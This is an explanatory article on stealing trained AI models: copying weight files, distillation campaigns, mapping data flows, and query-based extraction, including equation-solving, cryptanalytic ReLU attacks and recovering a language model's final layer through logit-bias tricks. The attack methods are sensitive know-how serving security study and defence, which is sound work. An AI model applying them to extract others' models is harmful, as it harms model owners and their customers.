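# Theft of trained AI models by attackers who can observe the data flows around them

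## What it means to capture a trained model

Model capture means obtaining, without authorisation, a trained machine-learning model's file, its parameters or a working imitation of it. The targets range from small programs that sort images or messages to the large language models behind chatbots. Many owners keep their models secret and sell only the models' answers, so most academic work on the subject concerns model extraction, the recovery of a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers. Capture is the broader term because it also covers copying the file. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) surveys more than 100 papers on stealing models and on preventing it. The earliest dates from 2005, and most appeared from 2016 onwards.

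### A model of seventeen numbers

A toy mail filter receives two numbers for each message, the count of links and the share of words in capitals, and sorts the message into "spam" or "wanted". It has three small computing units, called neurons, between input and output. Each neuron multiplies the two inputs by two numbers of its own and adds a third. If the result is positive, the neuron passes it on; otherwise it passes on zero. (This rule is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.) Two output units, one for "spam" and one for "wanted", each multiply the three neuron values by three numbers of their own and add a fourth to produce a raw score. The neurons hold nine numbers in total, and the output units hold eight.

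The seventeen numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. The architecture is the layout of two inputs, one layer of three neurons, and two outputs. To train the filter, a developer starts from random weights, then repeatedly runs it on messages that people have labelled and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Afterwards the weights stay fixed and the developer saves them in a file. Running the finished filter on new mail is called inference.

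The two raw scores are called logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. For example, logits of 2 and 0 become exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), or 0.88, for "spam" and 0.12 for "wanted". If the owner hosts the filter on a server, customers' programs send it requests through an interface called an API, and the owner chooses how much to send back. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists the options from least to most revealing: the winning label alone, the label with its score, the few highest scores, all the scores, and the logits themselves. The logits show to several decimal places how close the filter was to being undecided, which the label alone doesn't reveal.

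A large language model has the same parts but far more of them. It has billions of weights and a class for every word fragment that could come next. It produces text by choosing one fragment, adding it to the text so far and running again.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Someone with a thousand unlabelled messages could run them through the mail filter and train a new filter on the answers, without labelling any by hand. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that developers routinely distil their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions. The technique works just as well without the consent of the teacher's owner.

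### Four results of an attack

An attacker who copies the file gets all seventeen numbers, exact and in order. Copying it requires access to the file but no knowledge of machine learning.

An attacker can reconstruct the parameters by calculation. In the simplest version, which Oliynyk and colleagues call equation-solving, the attacker sends in inputs, records the outputs, and solves a system of equations for the weights. Even a flawless reconstruction from outputs can contain different numbers from the original file. Suppose one neuron in the mail filter has incoming weights of 2 and −1, an added constant of 0.5, and outgoing weights of 3 and 1. Multiplying the first three numbers by ten and dividing the outgoing weights by ten leaves the filter's answers unchanged. So does swapping two neurons along with their connections. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that someone who sees only inputs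 and outputs can at best find one of a large family of networks that all behave identically. This hardly matters for using the model, but an owner who compares the two files number by number may find no match.

An imitation is a different network that gives answers similar to the target's. It may share the target's architecture or belong to another class of model, and its weights need not be related to the original's. It also does not have to do everything the target can. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes general extraction of a language model's abilities from targeted extraction, and both from the recovery of parameters or architecture.

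Some attacks yield only partial knowledge of a model, such as the number and type of layers, or the settings that the developer fixed before training. This is not capture as defined above, because the attacker does not get a working model. It is listed here because many methods of recovering weights require the attacker to know the architecture beforehand. Oliynyk and colleagues add that a novel architecture can itself be worth stealing, to build a better model for some other task.

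### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

A copy can be good in more than one sense. Write f for the original model and g for the copy. Jagielski and colleagues define three goals:

- Task accuracy is the probability that g(x) is the correct answer, for inputs x drawn from the task that the model is meant to do.
- Fidelity is the probability that g(x) agrees with f(x), right or wrong, for inputs drawn from whatever distribution the attacker cares about.
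- Functional equivalence holds when g(x) = f(x) for every possible input.

Suppose the mail filter sorts 90 of 100 test messages correctly. Copy A also gets 90 right and fails on the same ten messages as the original. Copy B gets 90 right too, but it sorts those ten correctly and fails on ten others. Both copies have an accuracy of 90%, but Copy A has a fidelity of 100% on this test, while Copy B differs from the original on twenty messages and so has a fidelity of 80%. Judged by accuracy alone, the two copies would seem equally close to the original. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that matching averages of this kind can be a coincidence.

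Which copy is better depends on the attacker's plans. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020), a plain-language companion to the research, distinguishes theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants to stop paying for the API and has no use for the original's mistakes, so Copy B is good enough, and a copy that outperformed the original would be better. An attacker doing reconnaissance is preparing a further attack, such as a spam campaign that the real filter will let through, and needs Copy A because it has the original's mistakes.

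High fidelity is hard to reach by training on a model's answers. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of clothing, with an unrealistically strong attacker who had the victim's own training pictures and knew the training procedure. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of test pictures. Because training uses random starting weights and a random order of examples, the researchers then gave the copies the same random choices as the original. Agreement rose only to 93.7%, because graphics processors introduce small variations of their own. Without the shared random choices, the copies matched the original on only 67.1% of pictures altered to fool it and 60.2% of random noise images. These figures come from one small task, and the original was right only about 90% of the time, so they do not set a general ceiling. They do show that a copy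 can closely match the original on ordinary inputs and still be a poor guide to it on the unusual inputs that an attacker doing reconnaissance tends to study.

Functional equivalence is hard to confirm. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general, even when both sets of weights are known, meaning that no efficient method for all cases is known. In practice, people measure fidelity on a sample of inputs and infer the rest. The three goals remain in use, and *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) sorts later attacks by them. They fit language models less well than classifiers, because two good answers to a question may not share a sentence. A fidelity figure for a chatbot therefore means little until someone has specified what counts as agreement.

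### Neighbouring offences and hard cases

Using a model through someone else's account is not capture. The intruder gets answers at the account owner's expense but does not obtain the weights, and once the owner closes the account, the intruder has only the answers already collected. It becomes capture if the intruder uses those answers to train a student model that imitates the original.

Stealing training data is also different from capturing a model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks by what goes in and what comes out, and it lists recovering training examples from a model separately from recovering the model itself. An attacker who recovers the mail filter's training data gets other people's messages rather than the filter, though a captured copy of the filter makes it easier to go after that data. A stolen prompt, the hidden instructions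 that a business puts in front of each customer's question, is text fed into the model. Whoever has it must still rent the model to use it.

An engineer who loads weights onto servers as part of their job captures the model if they copy the weights to a private disk. The engineer already had access to the weights, but permission to run a model does not include permission to keep a copy. A check on the engineer's identity would not have stopped the theft.

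Suppose a laboratory gives a research model to outside scholars under a licence that forbids passing it on, and one of them posts the file publicly. That scholar has broken the licence but has not captured the model, because the scholar already held the file lawfully. The strangers who download the file have captured the model, though they would not have done so if the laboratory had published the file for anyone to use.

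A student model trained in breach of terms of service is the most contested of the three. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against these companies and three others in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, while accepting that distillation itself is legitimate and useful. Such campaigns do not involve copying the model's files. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the operators of a campaign the company disrupted in 2026 neither broke its encryption nor compromised a database.

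Under the definition used here, this is capture if the student ends up as a working imitation, because permission to read the answers did not extend to that use. Whether it is also theft is a separate dispute. Adversarial distillation may not meet this condition. OpenAI defines it as any systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs to help "train, reproduce, or improve" another, and a student can improve a little without resembling its teacher much. Anthropic reports how many exchanges each company made and which skills they targeted, mainly coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. The total of sixteen million exchanges is strong evidence that the companies attempted capture, but the evidence that they succeeded is weaker because Anthropic gives no measurement of how closely any student came to match Claude.

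### Why capture pays

Developing a model is expensive, and the final training run accounts for less than half of the cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for 22.6% and 12.3% of the total. Budgets have grown since. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that figure covers all uses, not just training.

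Copying a trained model costs very little compared with training it. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can carry in under half an hour. The thief still needs hardware to run the model, but benefits from the failed experiments behind it without paying for them. Citing Anthropic's share prospectus, EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) that the company delayed training a new model for over a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft.

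An imitator saves less because it must pay for the answers and for a training run. Anthropic says that distillation gives competitors powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say much the same. The saving is plausible, but the public accounts do not yet confirm it. Denain and Wu reason that if followers skip much of the costly exploration, they should spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs than a leader does. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

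### What the attacker can see

How an attacker can capture a model depends on which data flow they can observe. An attacker who sees only the model's output labels can train an imitation. One who sees logits at high numerical precision can calculate the weights if the network is small enough, as Jagielski and colleagues did for networks with a single layer of neurons. They also cite an attack that recovered the weights of deeper networks from the power consumption of the microprocessor running them. An attacker who can read the model file as it moves between two machines can copy it directly.

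An attacker who can observe a data flow may still fail to capture the model. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that respond to such a small region of possible inputs that an attacker with full access to the logits could need more than a trillion trillion queries to find it. These networks are worst cases built to prove a point, and attackers can usually learn more from querying real ones. Because each form of capture depends on particular data flows, each protection works only against particular forms. Withholding logits blocks the attacks that need them but not distillation from plain answers, and encrypting the stored file prevents neither.

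## Mapping the data flows and who can observe them

Anyone who must protect a model should begin by drawing every data flow that touches it, from the training data to the last answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. List each flow, including copies, backups and logs.
2. Name everyone who can see it, suppliers and staff included.
3. Note whether each of them is a passive observer, who can only record, or an active one, who can also choose what goes in.
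4. Write down what encryption hides from them and what it leaves visible.

Two invented systems illustrate this. The first is a bank's fraud model. Shops use an API to send it 30 numbers about each card payment, such as the amount and the hour, and get back a fraud score. The model has one layer of 64 neurons and a single output, for a total of 2,049 weights, which take up about 8 kilobytes at 32 bits each. The second is a large language model with one trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each, so its file takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Its developer hosts it and sells its answers.

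### Drawing the map

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) provides a useful starting list of 15 parts of a production system, using platforms at Uber and Google as its reference. In a research project, one person may do everything by hand on a single machine. In production, the owner retrains the model often because the data drift over time, and software moves each new version from training to a model repository, through validation, and out to the servers. Each update therefore transfers the weights again, and anyone who can read one of those transfers gets the whole model.

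Some flows are easy to miss. The system that monitors the fraud model's performance needs the model's outputs, so whoever runs the monitoring sees a second copy of the API traffic. A criminal with stolen card numbers has no API account but learns at the till which payments go through. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry for this kind of indirect access through a product that uses a model.

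Business partners who build on the service also belong on the map, because they relay other people's requests and answers and can read them unencrypted. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, guidance for Microsoft's own security reviews, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) tell reviewers to ask which customers and partners could act as a layer on top of the service, whether the owner could revoke their access promptly, and whether the model returns raw confidence scores that someone could record.

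Encryption protects data only between the point where it is encrypted and the point where it is decrypted. On the connection between a shop and the bank, it hides the 30 numbers and the score from the network operator, who can still see the addresses, packet sizes and timing. If the shop connects through a payment processor, the processor may decrypt the data and encrypt it again before passing it on. Disk encryption protects a model if someone steals the disk, but the server must decrypt the weights to compute with them.

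### Passive and active observers

An active observer, who can choose the model's inputs, can learn faster than a passive one, who can only record them. Suppose the fraud model returns only "approve" or "decline", and declines one payment in a thousand. A passive observer can guess nearly every answer in advance. The average information in an answer is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0.011 bits for p = 0.001. An active observer can send borderline payments, which the model might either approve or decline, and each of those answers carries up to one bit, almost 90 times as much.

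Bitton and colleagues make a similar distinction in their list of attacker capabilities. "Prediction access" means seeing a model's outputs, while "query access" means being able to send it inputs. They divide query access by whether the answer includes scores. A relay can have both kinds of access, since it passively reads its customers' traffic and can insert its own queries.

The table applies the procedure to a typical hosted model.

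| Flow | Who can see it | What is visible | Capture it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and code, on the way to the training machines | Data engineers, labelling contractors, cloud operator (passive) | Examples, labels, training settings | A similar model, at the cost of a new training run |
| Weights moving between training, storage and servers | Staff with access, cloud operator, intruder (passive) | The whole file, or only its size and timing if encrypted | Exact copy if readable |
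| Decryption keys sent to servers | Key administrators, intruder on a server (passive) | A few hundred bits | Exact copy, for someone who also has the encrypted file |
| Weights and signals inside a running server | Machine's operator, other users of the hardware (passive or active) | Memory contents, or side channels such as power use and timing | Exact copy from readable memory; side channels give the architecture and sometimes weights |
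| Requests and answers at the API | Customer (active) | Chosen inputs, with labels, scores or text in return | Imitation; calculated weights if the network is small and the scores precise |
| The same traffic at a relay or in a log | Reseller, monitoring supplier (passive; a reseller can also query) | Other people's inputs and answers | Imitation |
| Encrypted traffic on the network | Network operator (passive) | Addresses, packet sizes, timing | No working copy by itself |
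| Effects of the answers in the world | Cardholders, the public (passive or active) | "Approve" or "decline" | Slow imitation |

### How many bits a copy needs

Counting the possible recordings shows which of these flows could carry an exact copy of the model. An attacker who records B bits in total has one of 2^B possible recordings, so any procedure that turns the recording into a file can produce at most 2^B different files. If the true file is equally likely to be any of 2^K possibilities, the attacker's chance of producing it is at most 2^(B − K). K is the length of the file after the best possible compression. An attacker who is ten bits short of K succeeds at most one time in 1,024, and one who is a thousand bits short has no realistic chance. Queries don't count towards B, because the attacker wrote them and learns nothing from them.

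For the language model, K could be as high as 8 trillion bits. If the model chooses among 100,000 word fragments, each fragment of an answer carries at most log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits. Copying an incompressible file of that size exactly would therefore take at least 480 billion fragments. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported contained 1,000 fragments, together they would carry at most 270 billion bits, or about 3% of the file. The true share would be far lower, because most fragments of ordinary text are easy to guess from the ones before them. No analysis could produce an exact copy of such a model from that much text. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer the file itself in a little over two hours.

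The fraud model's size gives it no such protection. Its 65,568 bits would fit into about 5,000 fraud scores given to four decimal places, and a large online shop might collect that many in a day. If the API returned only "approve" or "decline", an active observer would need at least 65,568 answers and a passive one at least 5.7 million.

Having enough bits does not guarantee success. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, describes exact extraction as impossible because networks with different weights can behave identically. An attacker can instead reconstruct a functionally equivalent model, according to the taxonomy. This limit applies to attackers who see only the model's answers. It also makes little difference to the bit count, because the order of the fraud model's 64 neurons, which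 no answer reveals, accounts for only 296 of its 65,568 bits.

Imitating a model takes far less information than copying its weights, because many different sets of weights would serve the attacker's purpose. A student model with one billion 8-bit parameters is a thousandth the size of the trillion-parameter teacher. Public text and a public starting model can supply most of the information the student needs, so the teacher's answers only have to guide it on the tasks the attacker cares about.

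### Where the count stops

K measures only what the attacker does not already have. Suppose the language model is a public model to which the company has added 100 million 16-bit numbers. The attacker can download the public model, so only the added numbers are secret. They total 1.6 billion bits, or 200 megabytes, which 96 million fragments of text could in principle carry.

Reuse of this kind is common. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, 48.1% of whom said they take models from third parties and train them further. The survey did not measure how much those models differ from their public originals after training, so it cannot show how much of each model remains secret. For an owner who has built on a public model, the difference between the two models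 is a better measure of what is secret than the size of the file.

A similar exception applies to someone who holds the training data, the code and the random choices made during training. Together these describe the model, sometimes more briefly than the weights do. Small variations between runs on graphics processors would usually prevent an exact copy, as Jagielski and colleagues found, but the attacker would still have a model closely resembling the original.

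Encryption keys are the exception that defenders are most likely to overlook when they judge data flows by size. An attacker who has recorded a terabyte of encrypted model weights needs only a 256-bit key to decrypt them. Monitoring only for large transfers would miss the theft of that key, so the map needs a row for it, even though its flow is too small to carry a model.

### How NIST and MITRE classify the threats

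Neither of the two standard catalogues arranges attacks by data flow. Vassilev and colleagues sort them by the type of AI system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, through grey-box to black-box, where the attacker may only be able to send queries. They file model extraction under "privacy compromise", next to attacks that reveal training data, and explain that their field uses "privacy" for both kinds of secret, although "confidentiality" is the usual word in computer security. The label could mislead someone buying protection, because differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model reveals about any single record, gives no guarantee against extraction, as they point out.

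MITRE organises ATLAS by the stages of an intrusion, so model theft appears in several places. The July 2026 release has entries for levels of access, from API access to full knowledge of the weights. It also lists two ways to steal a model, extraction through the API and "Exfiltration via Cyber Means", which covers ordinary hacking. Both can lead to what ATLAS calls "AI Intellectual Property Theft". MITRE marks both methods "Realized", which ranks above "Feasible" and "Demonstrated".

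The catalogues also define extraction differently. Vassilev and colleagues define it as learning a model's architecture and parameters by submitting queries, though they also list side channels among the techniques. MITRE describes collecting a model's answers and training a separate model to mimic it, which is imitation. Two security reports could therefore use "model extraction" for attacks with different requirements and remedies.

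ATLAS is a better checklist for mapping data flows than the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, because it lists both theft of the model file and theft through the API. The taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and its index has no entry for copying weights off a disk, though Vassilev and colleagues also advise owners to secure networks and storage. Their taxonomy is more useful for classifying extraction methods, because it distinguishes calculating weights from learning them and from reading them off hardware.

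### What access real deployments give

Grosse and colleagues ran a survey between April and July 2023 to test whether the attackers in academic papers resemble the ones companies face. When asked what outsiders could access, 32.8% of respondents described the most common arrangement, in which outsiders can send queries and see the outputs. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access to data, queries, model or outputs, and a further 25.1% left at least one of the relevant questions blank. Only 7.7% said their model was public.

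They then compared the number of queries outsiders could send with the number needed in 40 model-stealing papers taken from the survey by Oliynyk and colleagues.

| Queries | Papers whose attack needs this many | Respondents who allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |
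| No reply | – | 19.1% |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes attackers have more access than they do in practice. The attacks in 25 of the 40 papers need between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only 12.2% of respondents set their query limit in that range. These attacks also work wherever there is no limit, so the mismatch is smaller than those figures suggest. Even the ten attacks that need the most queries could work on up to 16.7% of the deployments. The fraud model reasonably represents many deployments, since 27.2% of respondents worked with between 10 and 100 input features.

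In roughly 10% of the surveyed cases, outsiders could see outputs but could not choose the inputs. Grosse and colleagues found only one paper that came close to studying these passive observers as model thieves.

These figures probably understate the exposure. Grosse and colleagues grouped clients with employees as insiders, so a model open only to paying customers may count as closed. They also dropped a planned question about confidence scores, so it is unknown how many of the visible outputs were only labels. And respondents could not report side channels they didn't know about.

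A query limit also depends on the owner's ability to tell customers apart. Even with a limit of 100 queries per account, the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the campaigns against Claude could have sent 2.4 million queries.

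## Working out a model's parameters from its answers

Equation-solving works most directly on logistic regression, a common two-way classifier with no hidden neurons. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))), where w·x is the sum of the weighted inputs. Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker knows x and p, so each answer gives one linear equation in the weights. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 answers are enough to solve for them, as long as no equation follows from the others.

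Suppose a spam filter of this kind takes two inputs, and the attacker sends it three messages.

| x₁ | x₂ | Answer p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.3863 | b = −1.3863 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | w₁ + b = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.3863 | w₂ + b = 1.3863 |

The solution is b = −1.3863, w₁ = 1.3863 and w₂ = 2.7726. For a fourth message with both inputs at 1, the copy and the original both give a total of 2.7726 and a probability of 0.94.

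An attacker would need only 31 answers to work out the parameters of a logistic regression with the same 30 inputs as the bank's fraud model. The bank's model is harder to solve because its hidden layer adds many more unknowns and makes the equations non-linear.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that commercial services were vulnerable to model extraction. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then extracted them through the services' ordinary APIs. Each copy agreed with its original on every input they tested.

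| Service | Model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, census incomes | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, survey on steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The digits model has 650 unknowns, so the attack used 650 queries, which cost seven cents in total. Other Amazon models took more work because the service sorted each numerical input into bins before applying the weights. The researchers found the edges of the bins by changing one input until the output jumped. Including that step, a model with two inputs took 278 queries.

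Equation-solving also worked on small neural networks, although for these the attacker has to approach the solution by repeated adjustment, much as in training. One network had 2,225 unknowns, close to the fraud model's 2,049. After 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. Each answer from that network contained five scores, whereas the fraud model returns one, so the bank's attacker would probably need more queries.

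### Decision trees

A decision tree, which has no weights to solve for, sends each input through a series of tests to an end point called a leaf. Each leaf holds a label and a confidence score. The score often has enough decimal places to be different at every leaf, so Tramèr and colleagues used it to identify which leaf an input had reached.

The attacker then changes one input at a time. In the researchers' toy example, an item of size 50 reaches one leaf, while sizes 0 and 100 reach two others. By repeatedly halving the intervals between these sizes, the attacker finds that the leaf changes at 40 and at 60, so the path to the first leaf must require a size above 40 and at most 60. The attacker repeats this for every other input and every new leaf until they know the whole tree.

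BigML made this easier by accepting queries with missing values. If a test needed a value the customer had left out, the service answered from that point in the tree. An attacker could therefore start with an empty query and uncover the tree from the top down. On a tree of tax patterns with 318 leaves, this cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

### When the service returns only labels

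Withholding the confidence scores made these attacks require more queries but did not prevent them. For a two-way linear model, the attacker can pick one input that gets "yes" and one that gets "no", then search the line between them for the point where the answer changes, which is where w·x + b = 0. Enough such points determine the weights w and the bias b up to a common scale, which does not affect the labels. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with scores.

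For linear models with more than two classes, the researchers fell back on training a substitute on the target model's labels. They needed 26,000 queries on average to reach more than 99.9% agreement, about 100 times as many as equation-solving required. For neural networks, 108,200 queries gave 99.16% agreement on test data, and the researchers doubted an attacker would save any money that way.

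### Why ReLU networks reveal their weights

The ReLU rule, which replaces negative values with zero, gives an attacker a more exact method. In the toy mail filter, the neuron with incoming weights of 2 and −1, an added constant of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 3 adds 3 × max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) to the score. While the neuron is off, small changes to the inputs don't change this term. While it is on, raising x₁ by one unit adds 6 to the score and raising x₂ by one unit subtracts 3.

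Other neurons also contribute to the score, but their slopes stay the same on both sides of the point where this neuron switches. The change in slope there, 6 in one direction and −3 in the other, therefore comes from this neuron alone, so its incoming weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The attacker can then calculate the constant on the same scale from the position of the switch, for example x₁ = 0.25 when x₂ = 1. The attacker cannot separate the 3 from the other numbers but does not need to, because rescaling a neuron leaves the filter's answers unchanged.

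One ambiguity remains, because a neuron with weights of −2 and 1 and a constant of −0.5 would produce the same change in slope at the same place, but would be on where the first neuron is off. Cryptographers say the attacker has found the neuron's signature but not its sign. Finding the signs by trying every combination takes exponential time in general, because each extra neuron doubles the number of combinations.

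In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) turned this into an attack on whole networks. They recovered the first layer, used it to calculate what enters the second, and repeated the procedure there. Their largest target had 784 inputs, one layer of 128 neurons and about 100,000 parameters. Extracting it took roughly three million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003.

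The attack achieves that precision only if the attacker knows the architecture, can send any input, and receives the raw output of a network that calculates with 64-bit numbers. A payment API that accepts amounts only in whole cents already makes the attack harder, because the attacker wants to compare almost identical inputs.

### How deep the attacks reach

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to recover the signs in polynomial time, so the work no longer doubles with each neuron. It reported success on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 1.2 million parameters. However, *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the experiment took the signatures as already known, and that the existing method for finding signatures did not get past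 the third layer in practice.

In deeper layers, the attacker often had too few independent equations to work out a neuron's parameters, and could mistake a switch in a later layer for one in the layer under attack. After fixing both problems, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues carried out the first polynomial-time attack to produce a finished copy from queries alone. Their networks had eight layers of eight neurons, and the copy's output was within 0.036% of the original's on 73% of the input space. With the 3,072 inputs of the CIFAR-10 picture set, such a network has about 25,000 parameters, only about 500 of them beyond the first layer. The attack reached much deeper layers than the one from 2020, but on a smaller network.

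*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses only the labels a model returns. The attack follows the boundary between two labels. The boundary is flat except where it bends because a neuron switches on or off, so its shape contains the information that the scores would have given. The paper reports extracting 935,370 parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers.

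Two later papers qualify that result. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) shows that deep networks contain neurons that are almost always on. Such a neuron hardly ever produces a bend, and the number of queries needed to observe it switching grows exponentially with depth. The paper's partial remedy is to infer the neuron's weights from the next layer. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) adds that the sign-recovery tests behind the 2024 result relied on direct access to the network's internal values, which a real attacker would not have.

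Their own attack, which uses only labels, recovered networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on pictures of digits and clothing. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs, though these were random noise rather than pictures. If the networks take the usual 784 pixels, they have about 14,000 parameters each. For judging the risk to a model that returns only labels, 14,000 is a better starting point than 935,370.

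*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on convolutional networks that doesn't require knowing their architecture in advance. In these networks, which are common in image recognition, each neuron takes input from a small patch of the picture. The weights an attacker recovers for such a neuron are zero outside its patch, so the pattern of zeros reveals the size and spacing of the patches. The researchers recovered the architecture of the convolutional layers exactly in every model they tested, whether they used raw outputs or labels. An owner should therefore not count on a secret architecture to stop these attacks.

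Depth and low numerical precision still protect many networks. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) recovered none of the neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest ReLU network, even with access to the network's internal values. They recovered 51 to 57 when they switched to Leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of each negative value instead of zero. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes the query attacks as inapplicable to its targets, larger convolutional networks that use 16-bit arithmetic, because the attacks typically rely on 64-bit numbers and small, simple networks.

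### The last layer of a language model

These methods are even further from working on large language models. Their inputs are word fragments, which an attacker cannot change by a tiny amount, and the models contain components that the ReLU attacks cannot handle. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore started with the last layer instead of the first.

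A language model's final step multiplies a matrix W by a hidden vector h, a list of numbers computed from the text so far. W has one row for each text fragment in the vocabulary, so the result, z = W·h, has one number, called a logit, for each fragment. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of logits. In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, h has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, while z has 32,000.

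Imagine a model with five words and a hidden vector of two numbers.

| Word | Row of W | Logit for prompt A, h = (1, 2) | Logit for prompt B, h = (3, 1) | Logit for prompt C, h = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| cat | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| sat | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| on | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| mat | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |

The attacker sees only the logits. In every row, the logit for prompt C equals the logit for B minus the logit for A, so the third answer adds no new information. Any further prompt would also add none, because its column of logits would be a combination of the first two. The number of independent columns, called the rank, is 2, which is the hidden size.

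Real logits contain small rounding errors, so the attacker looks for the point after which further columns add only noise. Carlini and colleagues tested this on Pythia 1.4B, an open model, and estimated its hidden size of 2,048 to within two.

The same columns almost reveal W itself. The columns for A and B form a five-by-two matrix equal to W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix. More prompts cannot reveal the unknown matrix, because a model with different weights in W and correspondingly different hidden vectors would produce identical logits. For a hidden size of 2,048, the unknown matrix would have about 4.2 million entries.

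*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how an attacker can narrow this down by fitting an ellipsoid, or stretched sphere, to the logits. The model rescales its hidden vectors so that they lie on a sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid. The fit leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown, which takes about half as many numbers to specify.

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely fragments and let customers add a chosen amount, the logit bias, to any fragment's score. The researchers could raise four fragments at a time into the top five, subtract the known bias, and compare each with the fragment that was already on top. Repeating this gave them the full list. OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed the sizes the researchers found.

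| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The paper's summary gives a cost of under $2,000 for "gpt-3.5-turbo", which fits the instruct version but not the 1106 version. The researchers recovered the matrices of ada and babbage but chose not to recover those of the other three models, to protect the weights.

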